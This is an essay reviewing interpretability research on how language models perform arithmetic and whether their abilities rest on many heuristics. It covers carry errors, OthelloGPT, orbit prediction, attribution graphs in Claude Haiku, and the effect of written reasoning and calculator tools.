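Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, ran Gemma 2 2B, a small chat model that represents each digit as one token, on 319,972 additions with answers below 1,000. The model got 3,329 wrong. The hundreds digit was wrong in all but one of these, the tens digit in 66 per cent and the ones digit in 16 per cent.

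Errors such as 415 for 425, which is off by 10 but has the right hundreds digit, were almost absent. In at least half of the wrong answers, the hundreds and tens digits were wrong and the ones digit was right. An answer of this form can also be off by 10, as 392 is for 402, but Sun and colleagues do not report the sizes of the errors, so we can't tell how many were. In at least 18 per cent of the wrong answers, only the hundreds digit was wrong, as in 302 for 402. These counts suggest that most errors begin with the first digit, as the lookahead rule would predict.

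### Small transformers that learn to carry

Small networks trained only on arithmetic can learn to carry almost perfectly, so writing left to right is not in itself the cause of the difficulty. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) describes an early, less successful network with one layer. It learned separate steps for adding two digits, detecting a carry and applying it to the next column. It was about 99 per cent accurate but failed when a carry had to pass through a column that added up to 9. For example, it gave 555 + 446 as 0901 instead of 1001, which is the result of applying the one-digit rule and treating every uncertain carry as no carry.

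Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, then trained 46 networks, nearly all with two or more layers, on numbers of 5 to 15 digits. Twenty-nine of them made fewer than ten errors in a million test questions. Such networks correctly answer 5555555555 + 4444444448, where a carry from the last column passes through all the others.

The researchers found that the accurate networks sort each column into one of three classes. Digits that total 8 or less give no carry, 10 or more give a carry, and 9 is uncertain. The networks then use the columns to the right to resolve the uncertain ones. The two sums from the start of this section show how.

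| Column | 347 + 652 | 347 + 653 |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 9, uncertain | 9, uncertain |
| Tens | 9, uncertain | 9, uncertain |
| Ones | 9, no carry | 10, carry |
| Carry into the thousands | none | 1 |

A digit sum of 9 in the ones column is unambiguous because nothing can carry into that column. By the time the network reaches the equals sign, it has read everything it needs to resolve every column.

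The evidence for this algorithm is much stronger than for any proposed for a large language model. Researchers found its parts, in a workable order, in all 27 of the accurate networks that could add. In one five-digit network, they kept 48 of 152 components and replaced the outputs of the rest with their averages. The network retained 94 per cent of its accuracy, but it retained none when they kept 48 random components instead. In four networks they studied more closely, changing only the deciding carry changed exactly the answer digits that depend on it. They did not establish how a network selects the column that decides the carry.

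These networks had several advantages over a language model. They trained only on addition and subtraction, with new problems at every step. In 60 per cent of the training data, the researchers increased the share of difficult cases, for instance by changing digits so that more columns added up to 9. Such cases are rare in random sums, where four given columns all add up to 9 only once in 10,000 sums. Each digit also had its own token, and padding with zeros kept every place value in a fixed position.

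Single-digit tokens are not enough to prevent these errors, because Mistral and Gemma have them too. In the one-layer network, more practice on difficult carries sped up training but did not reduce the error, while adding a second layer with three attention heads did reduce it. Large language models already have dozens of layers, so they probably lack the practice or the fixed positions instead. None of these studies tested that on a large model, and Quirke and colleagues do not claim that their results transfer.

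In *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, Kruthoff (2024) describes two-layer networks in which the first layer mostly adds the digits in each column. The second determines which columns need a carry and then adds it. He reports "suggestive evidence" of the same arrangement in three language models with seven billion parameters. If he is right, large models may already have the parts of a carrying procedure but apply them unreliably.

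### One calculation in three formats

Changing how a calculation is written can make a model fail even when the answer fits in one token. On a set of 2,520 multiplications, Llama-3-8B got 75 per cent right when they were written in symbols, 97 per cent as Python code and 65 per cent as word problems. The smallest Llama 3 model, with one billion parameters, got 21, 73 and 48 per cent right.

In July 2026, Naganna and colleagues tested whether a model has separate mechanisms for these three formats. They studied Llama-3-8B and two smaller related models. For each format and operation, they ranked neurons in the later layers using 100 problems that the model solved, and kept another 100 for testing. They then looked for neurons that ranked near the top in all three formats.

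The lists overlapped most when they contained 50 to 100 neurons per layer. Longer lists overlapped less, which suggests that the formats share a small set of important neurons and that the other neurons matter mainly for one format.

To test the core, the researchers replaced the activations of all other neurons in the later layers with their averages. For addition and subtraction, faithfulness came close to that of the full model once the lists were 100 to 500 neurons long. Multiplication and division needed more neurons. When they removed the core instead, faithfulness fell quickly, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. They left the attention heads and the first 16 layers intact in these tests, so the results apply only to the last stage of the calculation.

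The researchers collected calculations that Llama-3-8B solved in one format, the donor, but failed in another, the target. They then reran each calculation in the target format, setting the core neurons to their values from the donor run at the final token only.

For addition and subtraction, this corrected more than 97 per cent of the failures, using lists of about 50 neurons per layer. For multiplication, it corrected 80 to 85 per cent. For division, copying from word problems to symbols corrected about 90 per cent, but results from code were more variable and got worse with longer lists. Using random neurons instead corrected almost none. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come mainly from different activity in a shared circuit rather than from different circuits.

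### What the repair explains

The problem with this conclusion is that the donor run already contains the right answer. The copied neurons are in layers 16 and above, where the MLPs produce the answer, so copying their activity is much like copying the answer itself. The success of the copying shows that both formats use some of the same neurons to produce the answer, but not why those neurons had the wrong activity in the failed run.

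The model may have failed because the attention heads delivered the wrong operand, because earlier layers encoded a word problem as a different operation, or because the operands arrived correctly but activated the wrong heuristics. Copying late activity would correct the answer in each of these cases, because it replaces whatever the earlier steps produced.

The repair does not even rule out separate circuits. A failed word problem might get its wrong answer from neurons outside the core. Giving the core neurons activity that strongly promotes the right answer could still correct the output by outweighing the contribution of those other neurons. Comparing the core with random neurons doesn't exclude this possibility, since random neurons contribute little to any answer.

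A better control would copy activity from a different calculation. If the donor's answer were 85 and the target's were 62, a response of 85 would confirm that the copied neurons carry a finished answer. Naganna and colleagues include this mismatched condition in their method but do not discuss its outcome with their main results.

To find out why the original run failed, researchers could start by copying only the operands that the attention heads deliver, then add one later layer at a time. If the correct operands alone fixed the answer, the arithmetic neurons would be working properly and the fault would lie in reading the question. If the repair worked only once the copied layers included the answer itself, the fault would lie in the arithmetic. This would also extend Nikankin and colleagues' failure analysis, which compared solved problems with different, unsolved ones, by keeping the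 calculation the same.

### Detecting an error from the model's activity

An error may be detectable from a model's internal activity before the model writes its answer. Sun and colleagues trained probes on Gemma 2 2B's activity at the equals sign of three-digit additions. In the last few layers, the probes predicted the first digit of the model's answer about 92 per cent of the time. Others identified the correct first digit more than 90 per cent of the time, even though the model was wrong on half of the examples. The best error detectors, which predicted whether the model's digit would be right, were about 95 per cent accurate.

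As with the probes for comparing numbers, these probes might be doing the calculation themselves. Sun and colleagues found that probes could read the operands' digits in layer 5, with 88 to 100 per cent accuracy, but could read the answer only in much later layers. If a probe needed only the operands to calculate the answer, it should have succeeded earlier. They conclude that the model's activity probably contains partial, noisy information about the answer, which the probes refine.

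The choice of examples raises another doubt. Gemma 2 gets only about 1 per cent of such sums wrong, but the researchers selected 800 examples, half of them errors. Suppose nearly all the errors occur where the tens digits add up to 9, as in the larger Gemma-7B. About 400 wrong answers would then have this pattern, compared with about 40 of the 400 right ones. A detector that responded only to the pattern, and not to whether the answer was wrong, would classify about 95 per cent of the examples correctly.

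The same imbalance could help a probe predict the correct digit. When the tens add up to 9, the first digit has only two candidates, and in this sample the model would usually have output the wrong one, so a probe could learn to predict the other. Researchers could check this by testing the probes only on sums whose tens add up to 9, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

Even outside their original task, the detectors were about 85 per cent accurate without further training, when tested on the additions in written solutions to word problems. Sun and colleagues then used one to decide when to ask the model to redo a step. Of 200 flagged steps, 178 were wrong. With the most effective messages, the model corrected 21 of the wrong steps (11.8 per cent) and spoiled none of the 22 correct ones.

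Finding errors was therefore much easier than correcting them, but the test set again contained far more errors than usual. If only 1 per cent of 10,000 sums are wrong, a detector that is 90 per cent accurate on both right and wrong answers will flag 90 of the 100 errors along with 990 correct answers.

### Correct sums and failed checks

A model can also calculate a sum correctly and still accept a wrong answer to it. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) asked four small models whether short solutions to word problems were valid. One solution stated that 5 + 8 = 16 and then concluded that Jane has 13 apples. The models often detected errors like this, where the two numbers disagree, with accuracy ranging from about 60 per cent for Qwen-2.5-1.5B to 99 per cent for a version of the same model trained for mathematics.

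All four models had much more trouble when the solution gave 16 in both places, and Qwen-2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell to 12 per cent. Yet every model got these sums right 100 per cent of the time when it had to complete them.

Bertolazzi and colleagues traced the checks to attention heads they call consistency heads, which attend strongly from the final answer to the earlier result when their digits match, whether or not the sum is correct. In a solution with 16 in both places, they replaced the activity of six such heads with activity from a solution whose two numbers differed. Qwen then detected many more of the errors, while replacing the activity of six other heads did not have this effect. Claude 3.5 Haiku also seemed to check 18 + 5 = 23 without first working out the sum, so checking by comparison may not be limited to small models.

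The order of the steps seems to explain the failure. The consistency heads are in the lower and middle layers, but probes could read the correct sum, 13, only in the higher layers, after the comparison was over.

To test this, the researchers took Qwen's activity from layer 22, where the correct sum is available, and added it to layer 1 at the next digit of the stated result. Accuracy on the repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points, with little loss on the simpler ones. Like the copying between formats, this intervention supplies the right answer, but the answer comes from the model's own processing of the flawed solution, so it is better evidence that the model had the information and failed to use it. All four models have fewer than four billion parameters, and the sums used only single-digit operands. Larger models have more layers, so they could have enough left to compare a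 result after calculating it.

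## Whether other abilities also rest on many heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues made their claim about arithmetic. Other researchers have described a network that follows a board game as a "bag of heuristics", and some suspect that the phrase fits much of what language models do.

The general claim is that a language model typically combines many partial rules in one forward pass instead of running an algorithm with a short description. The claim is limited to a single pass because a model that writes out its reasoning uses many passes, and it could follow a long procedure in writing even if each pass relied on partial rules.

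The word "typically" makes the claim hard to test, because evidence about a single ability can neither establish nor refute it. Settling it would require studying a representative sample of abilities, which nobody has yet done.

The tests are clearer for a single ability. The claim would be supported if a set of rules together accounted for most of the answers, removing a rule harmed only the inputs it covers, and the gaps between rules predicted the errors. Evidence against it would be an intermediate result shared by many different inputs, if changing that result changed the answers as a procedure would require. Testing unusual inputs also helps. According to *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025), the crucial question is often whether good performance has any chance of carrying over to inputs unlike those in the current test.

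Researchers often discuss this question in terms of "world models". *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes these as compressed models of how part of the world works, which capture causes and can produce predictions. It contrasts them with an earlier system that played a video game with a paddle, a ball and bricks, and seemed to have learned pixel patterns specific to that game without any general notion of a paddle or a ball.

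### Keeping track of a game board

The phrase "bag of heuristics" became associated with Othello, a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. Each tile placed must trap at least one of the opponent's tiles, which then change colour. *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (Melanie Mitchell, 2025) describes how Kenneth Li and others trained a small transformer on 20 million simulated games, each written as a list of moves such as E3, D3, C5. They gave the network, OthelloGPT, no information about a board or the rules, but it learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly.

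Researchers tested whether the model kept track of the board. Simple probes failed to label each square black, white or empty. Neel Nanda and others then changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", with "mine" and "yours" swapping colours each turn, and the probes read the board with 99.5 per cent accuracy. When the researchers edited the board in the network's activity, its predicted moves changed to match. Mitchell, a computer scientist, had doubted the earlier evidence because it relied on more powerful probes that might have computed the board themselves. She found the new evidence impressive, and she and some collaborators tried and failed to disprove it.

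In mid-2024, a group of students in a training programme studied how the network arrives at this board and found rules that each concern a few squares. For example, if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, one rule switches B4, C4 and D4 to "yours". The rule is wrong when B4 or C4 is really "mine", and later layers correct the mistake. The students concluded that the network probably combines many such rules, though they could not exclude a short algorithm operating alongside them.

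The students also studied how the network works out the legal moves from the board. A move is legal if the board contains one of certain patterns, such as a line of the opponent's tiles with one of the player's own at the far end. In three of the eight layers, they found neurons that detect about three-quarters of the 1,036 patterns almost without error. Removing such a neuron from one of the middle layers lowered the probability of the move its pattern makes legal by 1.5 per cent on average and barely affected other moves.

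This second stage is not a heuristic in the usual sense. A complete set of accurate pattern detectors would get every legal move right, so it would be an algorithm, although a long one. The rules for reconstructing the board are closer to heuristics because they sometimes fail. People who call OthelloGPT a bag of heuristics may mean that its rules are local or that they are unreliable, and there is stronger evidence that they are local.

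Many local rules running in parallel may also be close to the best that OthelloGPT's architecture allows. A person would update the board after every move, but OthelloGPT cannot, because information in a transformer flows only from earlier layers to later ones. Its representation of the board after move 20 is mostly complete only by about layer 5, so the first layers cannot use it when the network processes move 21. With eight layers and games of up to 60 moves, the network has to work out much of the board again at each move.

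Large language models have more layers, but still a fixed number, so a single pass cannot carry out a procedure that needs more sequential steps than there are layers. To that extent, the general claim may describe a limit of transformers as much as a pattern they learn in training.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

A network can also predict well without having learned the law behind its data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on ten million simulated solar systems. The model learned to predict the planets' next positions from their earlier positions, given at regular intervals, and reached an R² above 0.9999 on systems it had not seen.

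Newton's law says that the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them:

*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

The researchers trained the network further to predict this force, giving it the true value for a small share of positions. They then used symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to find the law its predictions implied. They got a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not involve distance. A simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law in all five samples.

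Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had learned separate heuristics for different tasks. But the comparison favours the simple method, which was given the masses. In most simulations, the planet was so much lighter than its sun that its path hardly depended on its own mass. A network could predict these orbits almost perfectly without representing the planet's mass, even though the gravitational force depends on it.

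The researchers partly allowed for this by giving the network two known force values from each test system, so that only the distance still varied within a system. They also trained a second network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the formula was still wrong, so the missing mass probably doesn't explain the whole failure. The first network may still contain a compact method for predicting orbits, perhaps one closer to Kepler's ellipses than to Newton's forces, because the researchers tested how it adapts to a new task and did not trace how it predicts orbits.

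They ran a smaller test on three language models of the time, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions from each of five solar systems, along with the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the others. Most of the predictions were poor. However, the prompt did not say that the numbers were forces, so the models had to recognise the quantity as well as calculate it.

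The team also tested transformers on Othello. They gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, trained a transformer briefly on 100 labelled examples and checked how it labelled other sequences of moves. If its predictions depend on the board, two sequences that lead to the same board should get the same label. A transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70 on this measure, and one without that training scored 0.71, where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. A second measure tested whether different boards get different labels. The transformer trained on Othello did worse on it, scoring 0.62 while the other scored 0.84.

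These scores suggest that learning Othello gave the network no tendency to rely on the board. But in the same study, it made the network much better at new questions that depend on the board:

| Question | Transformer without Othello training | Transformer with Othello training |
|---|---|---|
| Which colour has more tiles? | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Does black have more tiles in the top half or the bottom half? | 85.5% | 96.5% |
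| Does black have more tiles along the edge? | 96.7% | 99.6% |

The random labels have no connection with the game, and a network may fail to generalise from them even if it holds much usable information about the board. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that OthelloGPT has only disconnected rules.

Vafa and colleagues offer a more specific explanation, for which they have better evidence. The networks tended to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. When they trained one type of network to draw the board, its drawings often had squares wrong but still allowed the right set of legal moves. The networks may therefore keep only the information needed to predict the next move. That model of the game is coarser than the full board, but it could still be a single, coherent one.

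### Reliable and unreliable components in computer code

In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) used closing brackets to test how partial rules might produce errors. They gave seven models, with 124 million to seven billion parameters, unfinished code such as "print(str(str(str(457", which needs four closing brackets. All the models can write those four brackets as one token. Every model got every case right when one or two brackets were missing, but all the GPT-2 models failed every time when four were missing.

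The researchers checked whether the direct contribution of each attention head and neuron to the logits, taken alone, favoured the correct token over the other three possibilities. Of the 1,024 attention heads in CodeLlama-7b, a model for writing code, 27 were at least 70 per cent accurate for one number of brackets, six for two numbers and one for all four. That head, in layer 30, was almost always right, whereas the full model averaged 96 per cent. Most components that promoted the right token also promoted wrong ones, so the model's answer depended on the sum of many imprecise contributions.

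Rai and colleagues concluded that the models fail because unreliable components outweigh reliable ones. To test this, they multiplied the output of the best heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2. Strengthening ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0 to nearly 100 per cent on three and four brackets. In Pythia-6.9B, two non-overlapping sets of four heads each raised accuracy to about 100 per cent. That much redundancy is hard to reconcile with a single chain of steps leading to the answer.

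But the heads are only the last stage. A head in layer 30 of 32 may be accurate because earlier layers have counted the open brackets and it passes on the result. The researchers deliberately left out those earlier steps, so the model could be counting systematically there even if the heads then combine their outputs in a disorderly way. The evidence that some heads are reliable also comes from only four versions of one template, and the researchers acknowledge that such artificial data may exaggerate the benefit of strengthening those heads.

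They then applied the method to arithmetic, strengthening 30 heads:

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 17.5% → 17.5% | 19.7% → 23.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 25.4% → 31.7% | 0% → 2.5% | 14.4% → 34.7% | 19.9% → 34.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 82.3% → 84.3% | 87.9% → 88.0% | 74.1% → 80.1% | 78.2% → 79.9% |

Strengthening the heads removed only about a tenth of Llama's addition errors and a quarter of its multiplication errors. This may be because arithmetic heads mostly move the operands while the MLPs produce the answer, in which case strengthening heads is the wrong fix. Either way, the explanation that works well for brackets accounts for few of Llama's addition errors.

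### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

The best evidence of orderly steps comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". It might have stored a direct link between Dallas and Austin, or it might have first found the state and then its capital.

The attribution graph shows two paths from "Dallas" to "Austin". In one, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The other is a shortcut that bypasses Texas. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

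In one experiment, the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". A link between Dallas and Austin alone would not explain this answer. Other replacements also worked, although features for places that are not US states sometimes had to be made stronger.

The model can also separate an operation from what it applies to. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found that much of the computation used features common to all three languages. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in whichever language the question used. Replacing "small" with "hot" gave the opposite of "hot", and replacing the language features changed the language of the answer.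 These replacements had to be unnaturally strong, up to six times the normal activity in the case of synonyms. Even so, if the model used a separate rule for each word and language, we would not expect the operation, the word and the language to be so easy to change independently.

A third example involves planning. Haiku continued the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began, and they influenced the choice of "like" as well as the last word. Suppressing "rabbit" made the model write towards "habit" instead. The researchers had expected it to choose the rhyme only at the end of the line.

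In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended the next line with the inserted word in 70 per cent of cases. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, either because the model does not always plan or because their tool misses some plans.

In all these examples, later steps use an intermediate result, and the replacement experiments show this more convincingly than a graph could. A bag of independent rules has no such intermediate result. Other teams have found something similar for state capitals in open models, so the evidence for the Dallas result does not come only from Claude.

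### When rules and steps occur together

The same examples also contain many heuristics. The model uses a shortcut alongside the path from Dallas to Texas, and the sound of "grab it" activates several possible rhymes at once, much as an arithmetic neuron promotes several possible answers. When Haiku adds, it reuses a lookup for 6 plus 9 that also helps it work out the dates of journal articles, but it combines the result with a rough estimate.

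The two descriptions are compatible because they apply to different levels. A bag of heuristics describes how a model reaches one result, by adding up many contributions, while reusable steps describe how that result becomes the input for another. A network could identify Texas through dozens of unreliable clues, such as the names of cities, rivers and football teams, and then use "Texas" in the same way whichever clues it had relied on.

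The general claim depends on how much of the network's work passes through shared results of this kind. Suppose that, given any of 1,000 cities, a model can answer ten questions about the city's state. With a separate rule for each city and question, it would need 10,000 rules. If it first finds the state, it needs 1,500 rules, 1,000 to link the cities to their states and 500 to link the 50 states to their answers.

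The two arrangements also respond differently to new information. If researchers trained the model on a change of governor in Texas, without mentioning any city, a model that first identifies the state should give the new name when asked about Dallas, Houston or El Paso, while a model with a separate rule for each city should still give the old one. The share of answers that changed would roughly measure how much the model relies on the shared step, and researchers could compare it across many subjects.

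### Whether arithmetic is typical

Arithmetic may be unusually well suited to partial rules. The last digit of a sum and its rough size are easy to find separately, and together they determine the answer. A model can't work out a state capital this way, because approximate information about Texas doesn't lead to "Austin" unless the model has stored that fact.

Errors are also unusually easy to notice in arithmetic. A slight imbalance between rules can turn 158 into 168, which is wrong, but in prose it might only replace "large" with "big", which nobody would notice. Partial rules could therefore be just as common in language without causing many recognisable mistakes.

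Heuristics can cause mistakes when meaning and grammar conflict. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested models on nested sentences that describe implausible events. In one, the grammar required "orbited" as the action of a bicycle, but Google's Gemini chose "cycled around" and gave as its reason that this made more sense. Preferring the plausible reading is a good rule of thumb for most text. However, written reasoning involves many forward passes, and a model's explanation need not match its computation, as Haiku's description of its own addition shows, so the wrong choice is better evidence here than the stated reason.

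In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) asked whether arithmetic and language use the same parts of a network. They studied five open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B. Their ten tasks included calculating 2 × 1 + 3 in digits and in words, writing that expression in words without calculating it, and choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet".

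For each task, they used a form of attribution patching to score every connection between components and kept the top 2.5 per cent as the circuit. They then tested how well the circuit for one task performed on another. The circuits for calculating in digits and in words were similar, but writing out an expression used a rather different circuit from calculating it. The circuits for arithmetic and for grammar did poorly on each other's tasks.

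The most direct comparison was between a task on the structure of arithmetic and one on the structure of sentences. Linguists have long debated whether the two share the same kind of nested structure. Given 6 + 2 × 5, the model had to identify the multiplication as the first step, without doing the calculation. Given "many students study", it had to find the main word of the innermost phrase, "students". The models' circuit for each task could not do the other task.

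Kisako and colleagues also found that the circuit for identifying the first operation was not fully interchangeable with the one for calculating. They suggest that models may use memory or a bag of heuristics instead of working out the order of operations as a separate step. This is a guess, since they did not examine what the components compute.

There are other reasons for caution. They used one method to find the circuits and looked mainly at the first token of each answer. In Llama, the circuit for writing out an expression did reasonably well at calculation, which they attribute to surplus connections in a circuit of fixed size. They also point out that a small overlap does not prove independence, because a few shared connections could perform much of the computation. Anthropic's study of yes-or-no questions found that some of the attention heads used to check whether 18 + 5 = 23 are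 also used to check the colour of a banana.

If the circuits for arithmetic and grammar are mostly separate, findings about arithmetic neurons may not apply to grammar. But separate circuits can still work in the same way. A model might choose between "is" and "are" by adding up many partial rules in components it doesn't use for arithmetic. Kisako and colleagues show where the two abilities are located, but not how they work. To test whether grammar also rests on many heuristics, researchers would need to classify the neurons for grammar as Nikankin and colleagues classified those for arithmetic.

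### How the choice of examples affects the answer

Researchers have mostly studied tasks small enough to map completely. The sums of two numbers can be laid out on a grid, an Othello board has 64 squares, and the bracket study had four possible answers. On such tasks, a network has enough capacity to learn a rule for nearly every case. OthelloGPT has about 25 million parameters, and the students who studied it worried that this was far more than the game requires and left room to memorise rules. A task with too many cases to cover separately might force a network to learn a more general method, but it would also be much harder to map.

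Two of the research methods could each make an algorithm look like a bag of heuristics. The program that labelled Llama's arithmetic neurons could report only simple rules. Anthropic's transcoder is trained to keep few features active, so it may divide a smooth calculation into separate pieces.

Attribution graphs can also make a computation look simpler than it is. Researchers simplify these graphs by removing weak contributions, so even a thousand small ones would disappear, leaving a short chain that is easy to describe.

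Lindsey and colleagues call their published cases a biased sample. They acknowledge that their medical example, in which Haiku proposes a follow-up question about a patient, has textbook symptoms and one obvious candidate for the diagnosis. They got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even if every one of those prompts showed a clear chain of steps, the other three-quarters would remain unexplained, so the true share with such a chain could be anywhere from about 25 to 100 per cent.

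A fairer estimate would need prompts drawn at random from ordinary use and a test, chosen in advance, for what counts as a shared intermediate result. The researchers would also have to report the prompts on which the method found nothing.

### The argument over world models

Mitchell makes the strongest case that other abilities also rest on many heuristics. She argues that large networks can hold enormous numbers of specific rules, which can imitate a world model until a situation is new enough that they fail. This would explain why language models are so capable yet sometimes fail in seemingly inexplicable ways. In February 2025, she concluded that there was no strong evidence that language models develop abstract world models.

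She suspects that people use both heuristics and abstract models, but rely more on abstraction because their limited memory, speed and energy prevent them from learning millions of special cases. She suggests that machines may need similar limits before they generalise as well as people do.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, blames their design. In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, he points out that ordinary software keeps an explicit record of its world. A video game, for instance, may store detailed maps, each character's position and the contents of the player's inventory. Language models are built to work without such records, he writes, "to their peril". But OthelloGPT learned a record of the board that affects its moves, so a network can learn a model of its world even when none is built in.

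A large bag of heuristics may be good enough for many purposes. Quanta Magazine compares the search for world models to the parable of the blind men and the elephant, in which each man touches one part and mistakes it for the whole animal. Researchers look for a whole world model and find only separate heuristics, but a large model can hold a vast number of them, and together they can be very useful.

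Anthropic's researchers reject the idea that language models are only collections of separate heuristics. Six weeks after Mitchell's post, Lindsey and colleagues described Haiku's internal computations as "highly abstract" and as generalising across very different contexts. Their strongest argument is that they could replace one part of a computation, such as Texas or the word "small", and predict the new answer. Mitchell's conclusion does not take these experiments into account. The experiments show abstraction in a language model, but a link from a city to its state falls far short of a model of the world that could be run forward to predict what happens next.

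Mitchell proposes a test of her own view of OthelloGPT, predicting that its rules could not easily adapt to a ten-by-ten board. Surely they could not, but a perfect algorithm in the same network would also fail, because the network has no tokens for the extra squares. A fairer test would keep the normal board and use legal games that random play almost never produces, such as long games that stay in one corner for as long as the rules allow. If the network uses a general method, it should predict legal moves about as well as before. If it relies on rules fitted to common positions, it should make more errors, and the students' list of rules should make it possible to predict on which squares.

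## What written steps and tools change

Nikankin and colleagues suggested in 2024 that, because models rely on a bag of heuristics, improving their mathematics "may require fundamental changes to training and architectures", and that adjusting a finished model, for example by steering its activations, may not be enough. Their evidence came from prompts such as "226 - 68 =", which the model must answer in a single forward pass. Since then, many models have come to answer harder questions by writing out intermediate steps first or by handing the calculation to a program.

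### One sum in four columns

A model that answers 4,786 + 3,659 directly, one digit at a time, has to begin with the 8, which depends on carries it has not yet worked out. It can't rely on having seen this sum before, because there are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers. If it writes out its working, it can start from the right, as people do on paper.

| Column | Digits | Carry copied from the row above | Total | Digit written | New carry |
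|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 6 + 9 | none | 15 | 5 | 1 |
| Tens | 8 + 5 | 1 | 14 | 4 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 7 + 6 | 1 | 14 | 4 | 1 |
| Thousands | 4 + 3 | 1 | 8 | 8 | none |

Reading the written digits from bottom to top gives 8,445. For each row, the model copies two digits from the question and a carry from the row above, then looks up one total. For numbers of any length, the table needs only 200 entries, because there are 100 pairs of digits and each can come with or without a carry.

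Written steps help because they include the carry, which the model can then read in every later forward pass instead of having to predict it. Each token the model writes also adds a forward pass, so the model can perform procedures with more steps than the network has layers. A related remedy, one of several listed in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), is to train models to write the digits of an answer in reverse order, so that each carry is known when it is needed.

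Written steps do not correct a wrong method. The Qwen model in *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* chose 9.11 as larger than 9.8 even after writing out its comparison.

### How small errors add up

Splitting a calculation into steps helps only if the steps are very reliable. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the model never corrects a mistake, all *n* steps succeed with probability *p*ⁿ.

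| Accuracy per step | All of 100 steps right | All of 1,000 steps right | Steps at which the chance falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | about 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | about 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | about 6,930 |

Multiplying two nine-digit numbers on paper takes about 160 steps: 81 single-digit products and roughly as many additions. If each step is right 99 per cent of the time, only a fifth of the final answers will be right. At 99.9 per cent per step, 85 per cent will be. A model with a small error rate per step may therefore gain almost nothing from writing out its working. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) reports that long reasoning sometimes lowers accuracy on basic problems, because the models produce text that looks like reasoning without calculating correctly.

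Real errors are not always independent. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each. On every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total without writing any steps. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

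The researchers suspected that a model is more likely to make mistakes after seeing its own earlier ones. To test this, they replaced the earlier totals in the conversation with a set in which a chosen share were wrong. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models were affected at least as much, but models trained to reason in writing before each answer were not affected by earlier mistakes.

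Written reasoning also increased how many steps a model could complete in one turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without it, while R1, the reasoning version of the same model, managed more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. GPT-5 would need a per-step accuracy of about 99.97 per cent to have an even chance of completing that many steps without correcting itself.

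Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, studied long additions and found that the chance of misjudging a difficult carry was roughly the same at each one, as if the model were tossing a biased coin. Despite the apparent conflict, this is compatible with the finding about earlier mistakes, because they looked only at where the first such error occurred and could not have detected an effect that begins after it.

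### Handing the sum to a program

To use a calculator, a model writes an expression such as 4786 + 3659 in a format that a separate program can read. The program computes the result and inserts it into the text, and the model continues from there. The model's own arithmetic heuristics no longer affect the sum, but it still has to call the calculator when it is needed, choose the right operation and numbers, and copy the numbers and the result correctly.

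These remaining tasks can go wrong too. Bie and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without code execution on sums of up to 100 digits. With code, it was the only system they tested whose accuracy stayed close to 100 per cent on longer numbers. Its remaining errors came from not using the tool or from miscopying the answer. Adding two 100-digit numbers this way involves copying about 300 digits, so even at 99.99 per cent accuracy per digit, about 3 per cent of the sums would contain a copying error.

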